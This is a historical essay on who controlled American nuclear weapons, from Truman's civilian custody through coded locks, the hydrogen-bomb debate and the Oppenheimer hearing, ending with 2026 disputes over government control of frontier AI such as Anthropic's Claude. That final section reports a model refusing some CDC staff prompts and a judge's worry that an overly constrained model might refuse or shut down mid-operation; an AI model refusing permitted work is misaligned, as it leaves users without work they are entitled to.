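Two days after the meeting, Truman told his cabinet that he had turned Forrestal down. In a public statement on July 24, Truman (1948) called control of the whole program, including custody, a proper function of the civil authorities. His formal reply to Forrestal also gave more practical reasons: the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the state of the world.

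### A check on use

The strongest argument for civilian custody was that an air force without bombs cannot start an atomic war. It was especially persuasive in 1948 because the government had no written rule about who could order an attack. In May, Royall asked the National Security Council to settle this, and he listed as one possibility that the Joint Chiefs might act on their own initiative. The council answered in September with NSC-30, a paper that reserved the decision to the President. Until then, as The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains, Truman controlled the use of the bombs in practice because the Commission held them.

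Wellerstein argues that Truman wanted that control because he dreaded using the bomb again and did not trust the military to share his dread. The evidence for this is good but comes largely from Lilienthal, who recorded Truman's remarks in his diary and had a stake in the outcome. Truman was probably thinking of voters too, since Forrestal reported him as saying that after the autumn elections he might reconsider his refusal to give up the bombs. Still, in September he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order an atomic attack, but that he would do it if necessary.

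The Commission had weak physical control of the bombs. One permanent storage site, code-named Baker, had 11 Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, roughly 200 of whom provided security. Soldiers, sailors and airmen inspected and maintained the weapons there under the Commission's supervision. By 1950 the services had about 1,500 people trained for such work, and the Commission had no plan to manage without them. Bradbury's technical argument had thus lost most of its force within two years.

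Civilian custody was a real safeguard against an impatient commander or a misunderstood order. An officer who wanted to use a bomb without authority would have had to seize it openly, and his subordinates would have known that he was breaking the rules. If the bombs had been in his own depot, he could have disguised the act as ordinary duty. Eleven civilians could not have stopped 500 servicemen from taking the bombs, so custody would have done little against a large part of the armed forces acting together, though nothing in the record suggests that anyone planned such a thing.

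### Bombs abroad, cores at home

The design of early bombs made a compromise possible. The nuclear core came in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted before use. Without the capsule, a bomb contained high explosive and machinery but could not produce a nuclear explosion.

In June 1950 Truman permanently gave the services 90 bombs without their nuclear cores for training. After the Korean War began that month, he let them store coreless bombs in Britain, then on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, which had 11 on board when it sailed for the Mediterranean in September. The cores stayed in the United States with the Commission, ready to be flown out if Truman approved. The heavy parts were the hard ones to move, so this arrangement met much of the services' case for readiness, but they still had no usable weapon unless Truman separately decided to send the cores.

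Truman approved a small transfer of complete weapons to the military in April 1951. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, telephoned the White House after discovering that the Joint Chiefs had asked for the weapons. Truman saw him on April 6, but had already decided to approve the request. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the weapons, which went to Guam in late June. According to The President and the Bomb, the services never held more than nine complete weapons while Truman was President. The total stockpile in mid-1951 was 438.

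Dean's experience confirmed that the Commission's custody did little to limit the President. He and his colleagues had expected to give their views, along with the Secretaries of State and Defense, before any transfer. The act did not give the commissioners that right, and at least one of them thought their custody was already "an empty concept". The Joint Chiefs were less eager to take custody than their general position suggests, and had rejected as "untimely" a proposal from the Commission and the liaison committee to give them a capsule for every coreless bomb already abroad.

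In September 1952 Truman approved principles that provided for much larger transfers. The Defense Department would have custody of all weapons overseas and as many in the United States as it needed for readiness, and the Commission would keep the rest. The principles explicitly separated custody from use. If the President decided on an attack, he would authorize the Secretary of Defense to carry it out.

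### Eisenhower's transfers

Dwight Eisenhower put those principles into practice. In June 1953 he approved sending capsules to match the coreless bombs on ships and at bases under full American control. In December 1954 he agreed to disperse weapons overseas and to bomber bases at home as widely as military readiness required. The totals below come from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), except the last, which is estimated from that office's percentages.

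| Middle of the year | Weapons in the stockpile | Who had custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | The Commission |
| 1949 | 169 | The Commission, apart from short loans for training |
| 1951 | 438 | The Commission, except for a few complete weapons and the coreless bombs |
| 1955 | 2,280 | Divided, with capsules and complete weapons moving to the services |
| 1959 | 12,305 | The services, for about 82 percent |
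| 1966 | About 30,000 | The services, for all but about 1,800 |

Eisenhower at first kept the largest weapons out of military custody. The government was by then producing hydrogen bombs, and in August 1955 he ordered that any weapon above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, stay in the Commission's custody even at a military base. The Commission sent civilian custodians to air bases and ships, where they kept the capsules in locked compartments. Nobody could put a capsule into a bomb unless a custodian approved it and was present.

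The services soon found practical faults in this arrangement. Crews had to install the capsule before they loaded the bomb, so if they loaded an aircraft before the transfer order came, they had to unload it again. If a base sent its bombers away to escape an attack, they left with incomplete weapons and had to land somewhere before they could strike. A practice alert in June 1955 also revealed serious delays in handing over the Commission's weapons. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson added that the presence of a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

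Eisenhower answered these complaints in two steps, and each removed part of the civilian check. In April 1956 he approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon as soon as one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency, without a further decision by the President. He also gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States. Then, between June 1956 and February 1957, military officers replaced the civilian custodians. The Commission still formally had custody of its hydrogen bombs, but its custodian for a weapon could now be the commander of the bomber base or ship whose men would fire it, the same officer the Commission was supposed to check.

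Eisenhower dropped the distinction in February 1959 and transferred custody of the large weapons already at military sites. A year later he shifted the power to trigger a transfer of the remaining stockpile from individual commanders to the Joint Chiefs or higher authority. By the time he left office in January 1961, the services held about 90 percent of more than 18,000 weapons.

### Sealed weapons and short warnings

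Lilienthal had assumed that the Commission could hold the bombs in peacetime and deliver them when war threatened. New sealed-pit weapons undermined that plan. The nuclear core of a sealed-pit weapon is permanently built into it, so there is no capsule for a second agency to store separately. The Commission could control such a weapon only by holding all of it or another essential part, such as an arming plug.

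Missiles made it difficult to keep warheads in civilian custody until they were needed. A warhead that has to be ready at all times must already be on its missile, in a silo or aboard a submarine. In 1948 the handover to the military had added a delay to bomber missions that would take hours anyway. By the 1960s the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes, and a similar delay could have meant losing a Minuteman missile in its silo before anyone fired it.

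The new weapons weakened the case for a handover between agencies but strengthened the need for some kind of check, because there were more weapons in more places and far more people could physically reach them. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want a weapon always to work when they order it and never to work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or an unauthorized act. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. Keeping capsules separate made unauthorized use very difficult but could have prevented a prompt response, while a complete bomb on a waiting aircraft was ready for prompt use but less protected against unauthorized use.

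### Coded locks

The problem was worst in Europe, where the United States supplied warheads for allied forces. By 1960 some allied squadrons kept two aircraft with American bombs on fifteen-minute alert. An American custodian was supposed to control each weapon until the order came. The Defense Department counted this as American custody because it would take "an act of force" for anyone else to get the weapon.

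Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the Joint Committee, doubted that the United States still had custody once an allied plane took off with American weapons aboard. After touring European bases in late 1960, his subcommittee reported serious doubts that these arrangements complied with the law, which forbade foreign governments to possess American atomic weapons. It also complained that Congress had learned of the arrangements late. It recommended putting a permissive action link on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

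A permissive action link is a lock inside the weapon or its firing system that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. Headquarters sends the code only with an authorized order, so a crew can have full possession of a bomb, and store, guard and load it, without being able to explode it. Some later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

In April 1962 President John Kennedy ordered the Commission to develop the locks as soon as practicable for weapons supporting allied forces. A presidential directive of June 1965 extended the locks to American forces under NATO commands in continental Europe, with priority for weapons on alert. The Commission thus helped to build the locks that were replacing its custody of the bombs.

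Locks eased Feaver's dilemma more than a second agency did, because a code could be sent faster than a capsule could be delivered. They did not remove it, because a headquarters that lost its communications could not send the code. For that reason the Navy long resisted putting locks on its submarine missiles. The locks could stop a thief, an ally or a disobedient crew, but not the officers who had the codes, whereas the Commission's custodians had at least belonged to a separate chain of command.

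### The last 1,800

The Commission tried once more to slow the transfers in February 1961, when its acting chairman told the new President that it would delay Eisenhower's final dispersal order so that Kennedy could review it. The Commission worried that more weapons would go to foreign soil and that further transfers would erode the civilian control Congress had intended. Roswell Gilpatrick, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, denied that transfers to his department eroded civilian control. He had a fair point, because the National Security Act of 1947 had placed the services under a civilian Secretary of Defense, who could not have been a regular officer within the previous ten years. But civilians had also headed the War and Navy Departments in 1946, and Congress had still wanted a second agency to hold the bombs.

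Kennedy approved most of the plan that May, though he held back further weapons for allied forces and wanted a substantial reserve kept at the national storage sites. By 1966 the Commission had custody of only about 6 percent of the stockpile, all of it at military sites. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who then chaired the Commission, decided that keeping custody served no practical purpose and proposed giving up the rest. The change would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and the two agencies signed the agreement in March. Congress had not significantly amended the delivery clause, even when it rewrote the act in 1954.

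Congress abolished the Commission in 1975, and its weapons work passed to the Department of Energy two years later. Today the Energy Department, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, designs and produces nuclear warheads and certifies that they still work. The Defense Department states what it needs, stores and guards the finished weapons, and mounts them on its missiles and aircraft. The Energy Department takes a warhead back when it needs major repairs or when the government retires it. The two departments settle production plans in the Nuclear Weapons Council, which replaced the Military Liaison Committee in the 1980s. The President approves the size of the stockpile, and only the President can authorize a nuclear attack.

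## What the civilian commission restrained and what it did not

The Commission handed finished bombs over to the military in stages, but until 1975 it oversaw their design, made the material for them and set many of the safety rules for work with radiation. The scientists who fought for civilian control in 1945 had expected civilian managers to keep fewer secrets, give more weight to peaceful uses and answer to the voters. The Commission often fell short of these hopes, and the military was only sometimes to blame. Some of its failures came from secrecy, and others from its mission, because Congress had told it to produce bombs and later to promote reactors.

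### The advisers oppose the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced on September 23, 1949, that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, a commissioner and former investment banker, sent his colleagues a memorandum urging them to work intensively on the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. He wrote in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) that he believed the memorandum had started the debate. A Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused and released energy. Deuterium is cheap, and designers could make the explosion larger by adding more of it, but nobody yet knew how to make the process work.

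The Commission turned to its part-time scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee's advice on technical matters had almost always been decisive. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30 and heard from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, reports that the chiefs' chairman, General Omar Bradley, said the weapon's main advantage would be psychological. A few days later Strauss pointed out that the Commission did not know whether the armed services wanted the bomb. The first pressure for it came from civilians: Strauss, some members of Congress, and physicists such as Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller.

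Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, reported that no member would endorse a high-priority program. Some of the reasons were technical, since the bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen made in reactors, and nobody could be sure a design worked without building and testing it. Even so, the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Its members objected more strongly to the bomb's size, because nobody could confine such an explosion to military targets.

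Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and argued that the existing atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals if the Soviet Union ever used one. Enrico Fermi and the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but rather than renounce it unconditionally, they wanted to invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a violation, because a country developing the weapon would test it.

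The committee was not opposed to atomic weapons in general. In the same report it asked the Commission to study building more plants for fissionable material, whatever the expense, and to work harder on battlefield bombs. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that committee members Oppenheimer and Fermi had also changed their minds about the Super. They supported it during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported work on it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949.

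### The commissioners split and McMahon presses

On November 9, Lilienthal sent Truman a memorandum of the commissioners' views (Lilienthal 1949, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). He, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted Truman to approach the Soviet government secretly about international controls, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean argued that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

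The commissioners normally decided for themselves, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of weapon. They told Truman they considered it their duty to put this decision to him because a single Super could destroy 100 square miles or more. They also gave him a list of points on which all five agreed, some of which weakened the case for or against the Super. They thought the Soviet Union could probably build one about as fast as the United States could, but that a Super program might not greatly increase the area American forces could destroy by 1956, compared with continued work on atomic bombs.

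McMahon, whose first bill had given the military no role on the Commission, now chaired the Joint Committee and became one of the strongest advocates of the hydrogen bomb. He told Teller that the advisers' report made him sick. With help from William Borden, the committee's staff director, he wrote Truman a long letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He accused the bomb's opponents of contradicting themselves by calling it uniquely terrible while doubting that it had much military value. By his figures, one hydrogen bomb might destroy 1,000 square miles, which would otherwise take about 143 atomic bombs. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

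The contradiction was less serious than McMahon thought. A bomb can be far too large for nearly every military target and still kill an enormous number of civilians, and he conceded that his opponents could find only two or three Soviet cities big enough to need one. His moral argument was harder to answer, because the advisers who called the Super genocidal were content to rely on a large stock of atomic bombs for reprisals against the Soviet Union. He also objected, fairly, that under the Fermi–Rabi pledge the United States would accept a promise without any inspection after insisting on strict inspection for three years.

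The Joint Chiefs took a formal position only after the civilians had argued for weeks. On November 23 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that the United States had to find out whether the bomb was feasible. According to Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, McMahon had earlier read the Commission's report aloud to the Chiefs, commenting as he went. If so, the chairman of the committee that supervised the civilian agency was helping to recruit the military against the agency's advice.

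Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so sharply that the three met only twice, and Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' paper straight to Truman. By January 19, 1950, Bundy writes, Truman had decided that the Chiefs' position "made good sense". When his advisers brought him their recommendation at a seven-minute meeting on January 31, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They nodded, and he said there was no choice.

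In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman said only that he had told the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". According to an archive's summary, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), his private letter to Lilienthal added that the Commission and the Defense Department would jointly set the scale and pace of the work, and that officials could release nothing more about it without his approval. The 1946 Act had given the services a right to be consulted and to appeal, but Truman gave their department an equal say on this weapon.

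In March 1950 Truman secretly ordered an all-out program to develop the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a hydrogen device on November 1, 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon less than a year later.

### From nine weapons to more than 18,000

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the size of the stockpile for each of the Commission's first fifteen years. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

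| Year | Weapons | Total megatons | Weapons built that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 7 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 264 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 7,178 |

In 1960 the plants built almost 20 weapons a day. The average weapon's explosive force rose from about 20 kilotons in 1946 to more than a megaton in 1960.

The Commission could not have held these numbers down by itself, because the President set its production of fissionable material and bombs every year. It could have argued for less, but its own scientific advisers were dissatisfied with the scale of production in 1949. That November, while Lilienthal was looking for an alternative to the Super, he considered a new high-priority program of atomic bombs. Truman approved large expansions of the plants in the early 1950s, and Eisenhower used the output to fill the arsenal. Military officers might have built even more, but these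 figures don't look like the result of civilian restraint.

### An argument in front of the President

Coffey goes further about the hydrogen bomb. He argues that if Truman had accepted the case made against it in 1949, this would only have delayed the American bomb. In his view, the Soviet Union was already working on one and would eventually have succeeded, and the United States would then have built its own in a crash program.

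But the date might have mattered. The physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advisers had been basically right. In a later book, he compared the two countries' tests and found that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to catch up, and their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime. Bundy accepts this on technical grounds but doubts that any President could have survived the political damage. He thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but regrets that nobody gave Truman a third.

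The third option was an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test a hydrogen bomb, which each country could have verified without inspectors. The Fermi–Rabi pledge came close to this. The pledge reached Truman in one sentence of the Commission's memorandum and in the attached advisers' report. But nobody asked the two physicists to develop the idea, and the officials who did the staff work never studied it. Stalin might well have refused. Still, such an agreement would have been most useful before either side had tested the weapon, so there was little time to seek one.

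Defenders of civilian control can reply, with good evidence, that the Commission at least forced an argument in front of the President. Three of the five commissioners and all eight advisers present opposed a crash program, and they could tell him so in writing. Under the May–Johnson bill, an officer serving as administrator might have treated the Super as one more improved weapon and started work. The commissioners could have done the same, but they insisted that the decision was a question of national policy.

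That was a real but modest gain, because Truman did not have to listen carefully. He did not read the analysis behind the final recommendation. Newspapers had begun to write about the Super, and he hurried to decide before the public joined in. Secrecy had already weakened the advice he received. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner on the subject, never learned how many atomic bombs the country had. The three commissioners who opposed the Super wanted Truman to explain his decision publicly, and McMahon wanted him to take the whole problem to the United Nations. The people who knew most about the weapon disagreed about building it but largely agreed that the public should hear about it, yet Truman kept the debate secret until he had decided.

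### Experiments on patients

Secrecy did more direct harm in medicine. In April 1945 doctors working for the Manhattan District injected plutonium into a construction worker who was in the army hospital at Oak Ridge after a car accident. By July 1947 doctors there and in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco had injected 18 patients. They wanted to learn how quickly the body excretes plutonium, so they could estimate from a worker's urine how much he had absorbed. The information helped protect thousands of workers, but the patients could not benefit. Only the last patient's chart contains a note that doctors had explained the experiment to him.

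The army began the injections, and the last one took place after the Commission had taken over. In April 1947 the Commission adopted both a humane rule on human experiments and a policy of hiding past violations of it. Colonel O. G. Haywood, an army engineer on the Commission's staff, instructed Oak Ridge to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Less than two weeks later Carroll Wilson, the Commission's civilian general manager, wrote that doctors could give patients radioactive substances only if they expected a medical benefit and had records proving that the patient had understood and agreed. In November he used the phrase "informed consent", long before it was common in medicine.

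President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994, after a newspaper identified several of the plutonium patients. In October 1995, the committee reported that federal agencies had sponsored almost 4,000 radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used traces of radioactive material that were unlikely to hurt anyone. The committee found that officials had kept the plutonium injections secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, even when national security was no longer a reason. It also found little sign that Wilson's rules had reached the researchers who were supposed to follow them. It recommended an apology and compensation for the patients or their families.

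Military management might have been no better. The Defense Department adopted a strict rule on written consent in 1953 but classified it top secret, so many of its own researchers probably never saw it. The commission and the Defense Department each wrote a decent rule but did not make sure that researchers obeyed it, and secrecy kept patients, journalists and courts from holding them to it.

In December 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released radioactive iodine in an operation called the Green Run, contaminating about 500,000 acres. The Air Force had requested the release to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and the Commission yielded. People living nearby could not object because the operation was secret.

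The military was not responsible for the harm to uranium miners. The Commission was the only lawful buyer of American ore until 1966, and it set prices and built roads to encourage mining. But it maintained that it had no duty to regulate safety in mines it did not own, although radon gas in badly ventilated tunnels was causing lung cancer. The 1995 committee concluded that the government had failed to require ventilation and to warn the miners adequately. The Commission dealt with the mines mainly to get uranium, and it gave too little attention to the miners.

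### Promoter and regulator

Congress created a similar conflict in 1954, when it let companies own power reactors and told the Commission both to help the new industry grow and to decide whether each reactor was safe. A regulator sometimes has to delay a project or announce that something is wrong with it, which can undermine the early orders and public confidence that a promoter wants.

The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of power companies wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fissionable material than it uses, near Detroit. The Commission's own reactor safety advisers reported that they did not have enough evidence to be confident it would be safe. The Commission withheld their report and issued a construction permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without dangerous releases outside the plant. The permit was still a bad sign, because the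 Commission had hidden the doubts of advisers it had asked to look for problems.

During the 1960s more critics attacked the Commission's standards on radiation, reactor design and the choice of sites. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission was not properly applying the new law on environmental reviews. By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate the Commission's job of promoting it from its job of regulating it. Opponents wanted a stricter regulator, while supporters hoped that people would trust an independent one. The oil crisis had also given the government another reason to want an agency for energy research.

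Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and weapons. The new regulator had no general authority over the weapons plants, so the agency that ran them still judged their safety.

### The Joint Committee as overseer and promoter

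The Joint Committee could have corrected many of these failures, since it knew more about the Commission than almost any congressional committee knew about an agency. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. It also gained the power to review and object to some executive decisions before they took effect, a kind of "legislative veto" that the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in 1983.

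These powers gave a few well-informed members influence, but secrecy kept the evidence from the rest of Congress, so other members could not easily challenge the committee's conclusions. A senator who questioned the number of bombs would have had to rely on committee members, who had usually helped to increase it.

The Joint Committee pushed for more production under both parties. Its civilian staff director, Borden, openly ridiculed the Commission's assurances that it was moving as fast as possible toward a thermonuclear reaction, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*. Those assurances had come from Brigadier General McCormack, who headed the Division of Military Application, so Borden was more impatient for the weapon than the officer in charge of developing it. Pry argues that Congress often played the dominant role in building the country's nuclear forces,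 and that historians have given it too little credit. His argument also supports the critics' charge that the overseers promoted the program they were supposed to check.

The committee sometimes restrained the Commission. Two of its leading members, Clinton Anderson and Chet Holifield, objected to the secrecy over the Detroit reactor, and in 1957 Congress gave the reactor safety advisers permanent legal status and made their reports public. Holifield's inquiry into American bombs in Europe helped bring in coded locks. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) published a study of the hydrogen bomb and international control, which McMahon had ordered the previous autumn. The committee could be strict when it wanted a safer or more open program, but it seldom wanted a smaller one. In 1970 it resisted giving the new Environmental Protection Agency authority over radiation standards. Congress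 abolished the committee in August 1977.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb later counted against him. He left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the Commission, with access to secrets. In November 1953 Borden, who had left the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access while they investigated. Strauss had become the Commission's chairman that summer, and Kenneth Nichols, now retired from the army, had become its general manager. In December Nichols signed a letter of charges against him.

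Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives and the false statements he had made to security officers during the war. Groves had known much of this when he insisted on clearing Oppenheimer in 1943, and the Commission had reviewed his file in 1947 and kept his clearance. But the letter also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board under Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, heard the case in private in April and May 1954. The Commission's lawyer could read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not. Teller testified that he would feel "more secure" if Oppenheimer had no say in public matters. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance.

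Gray's majority held that Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb was not itself a reason to exclude him, but came close to making it one by writing that an adviser on such questions needed a "genuine conviction" that the country must have the strongest possible offensive forces. Bundy points out that Eisenhower would have failed this test. Oppenheimer had also favored battlefield weapons and air defense, which the Air Force disliked because they competed with its bombers for money and fissionable material. An adviser who thought the country needed a different mix of weapons could therefore look like a security risk.

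The commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer on June 29, a day before his contract ran out. They dropped his position on the hydrogen bomb from their reasons and relied on his character and associations, two of the subjects that the 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate. Smyth, who had opposed the bomb with Lilienthal in 1949, cast the only vote for him.

Strauss could have let Oppenheimer's contract expire if he had only wanted to stop asking him for advice. By taking away his clearance, the Commission prevented other agencies from consulting him on secret work and warned his colleagues that they might be punished for disagreeing. No scientist could advise on atomic weapons without access to secrets, and the agency that received the advice also controlled the access. The May–Johnson bill would have given its commission much the same power over scientists, and the civilian agency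 that the bill's opponents had fought for used that power against the best-known scientist of the wartime project.

Military hostility contributed to the case against Oppenheimer, but civilians made the accusation, pursued it and ruled on it. The 1946 Act also contributed. Groves testified that he would not have cleared Oppenheimer in 1954 under the Commission's reading of the Act, although he did not think him disloyal. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the Commission's decision, saying it had broken its own rules.

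## Who in the US government would control frontier AI: the current positions

As of December 2026, no American law does for AI what the 1946 Act did for atomic energy. Private companies own the country's frontier models, choose what to train next and mostly decide when to release it. The government is a large customer with some power to inspect models and restrict exports. Congress has not decided which officials should use that power, so during 2026 several departments acted on their own, mostly under laws written for other purposes.

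### A contract dispute over military use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was an established military supplier before the government turned against it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That September, President Donald Trump revived the name Department of War for the Defense Department.

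Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. That autumn the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of the other restrictions but kept these two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

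On February 24 Hegseth gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that, between the two threats, the department was treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

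Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He then formally designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders.

The two sides were arguing about only one of the four powers, use. Anthropic owned Claude and decided how to train it. The department and its contractors already had a kind of custody, because Anthropic gave them a finished model that it could not monitor, change or switch off once they had deployed it. Anthropic's only control over use was a contractual promise that it had no technical means of enforcing.

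Hegseth nevertheless accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The best evidence for this is a declaration by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department. He stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their two rules. Having to call a supplier during an operation would take some authority away from a commander, but he would have had to call only about a use that the contract prohibited. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

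### Opposite rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism and had punished it without a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute at issue. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose these penalties. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the date of the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

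The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law on September 25 by a vote of two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

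Katsas's concern can be reasonable even though Lin was right that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model. A model that learned during training to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on a classified network. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar but smaller problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The department tests each new Claude model before approving it and could check for such refusals then. Any company's model carries this risk, so blacklisting one supplier does little to reduce it.

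Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026) thinks in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

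If both rulings stand, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot forbid those contractors to deal with Anthropic elsewhere. Whether the department will use Claude may already be settled in practice, since Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

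### Voluntary access to new models

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order dated June 2 on how the government would examine new models. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

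Under the order, officials would develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump gave his departments 60 days to set this up, until August 1, the eightieth anniversary of the 1946 Act.

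The NSA belongs to the Department of War, and a serving general or admiral normally heads it. The order therefore gives its most important technical judgment to a military officer, who must first consult civilian officials. It considers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon might not be covered. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing for developing or releasing a model.

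### Eighteen days in June

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement under a different law. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could not provide its newest models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5, to any foreign person without a license. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer worldwide. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the government's action unprecedented.

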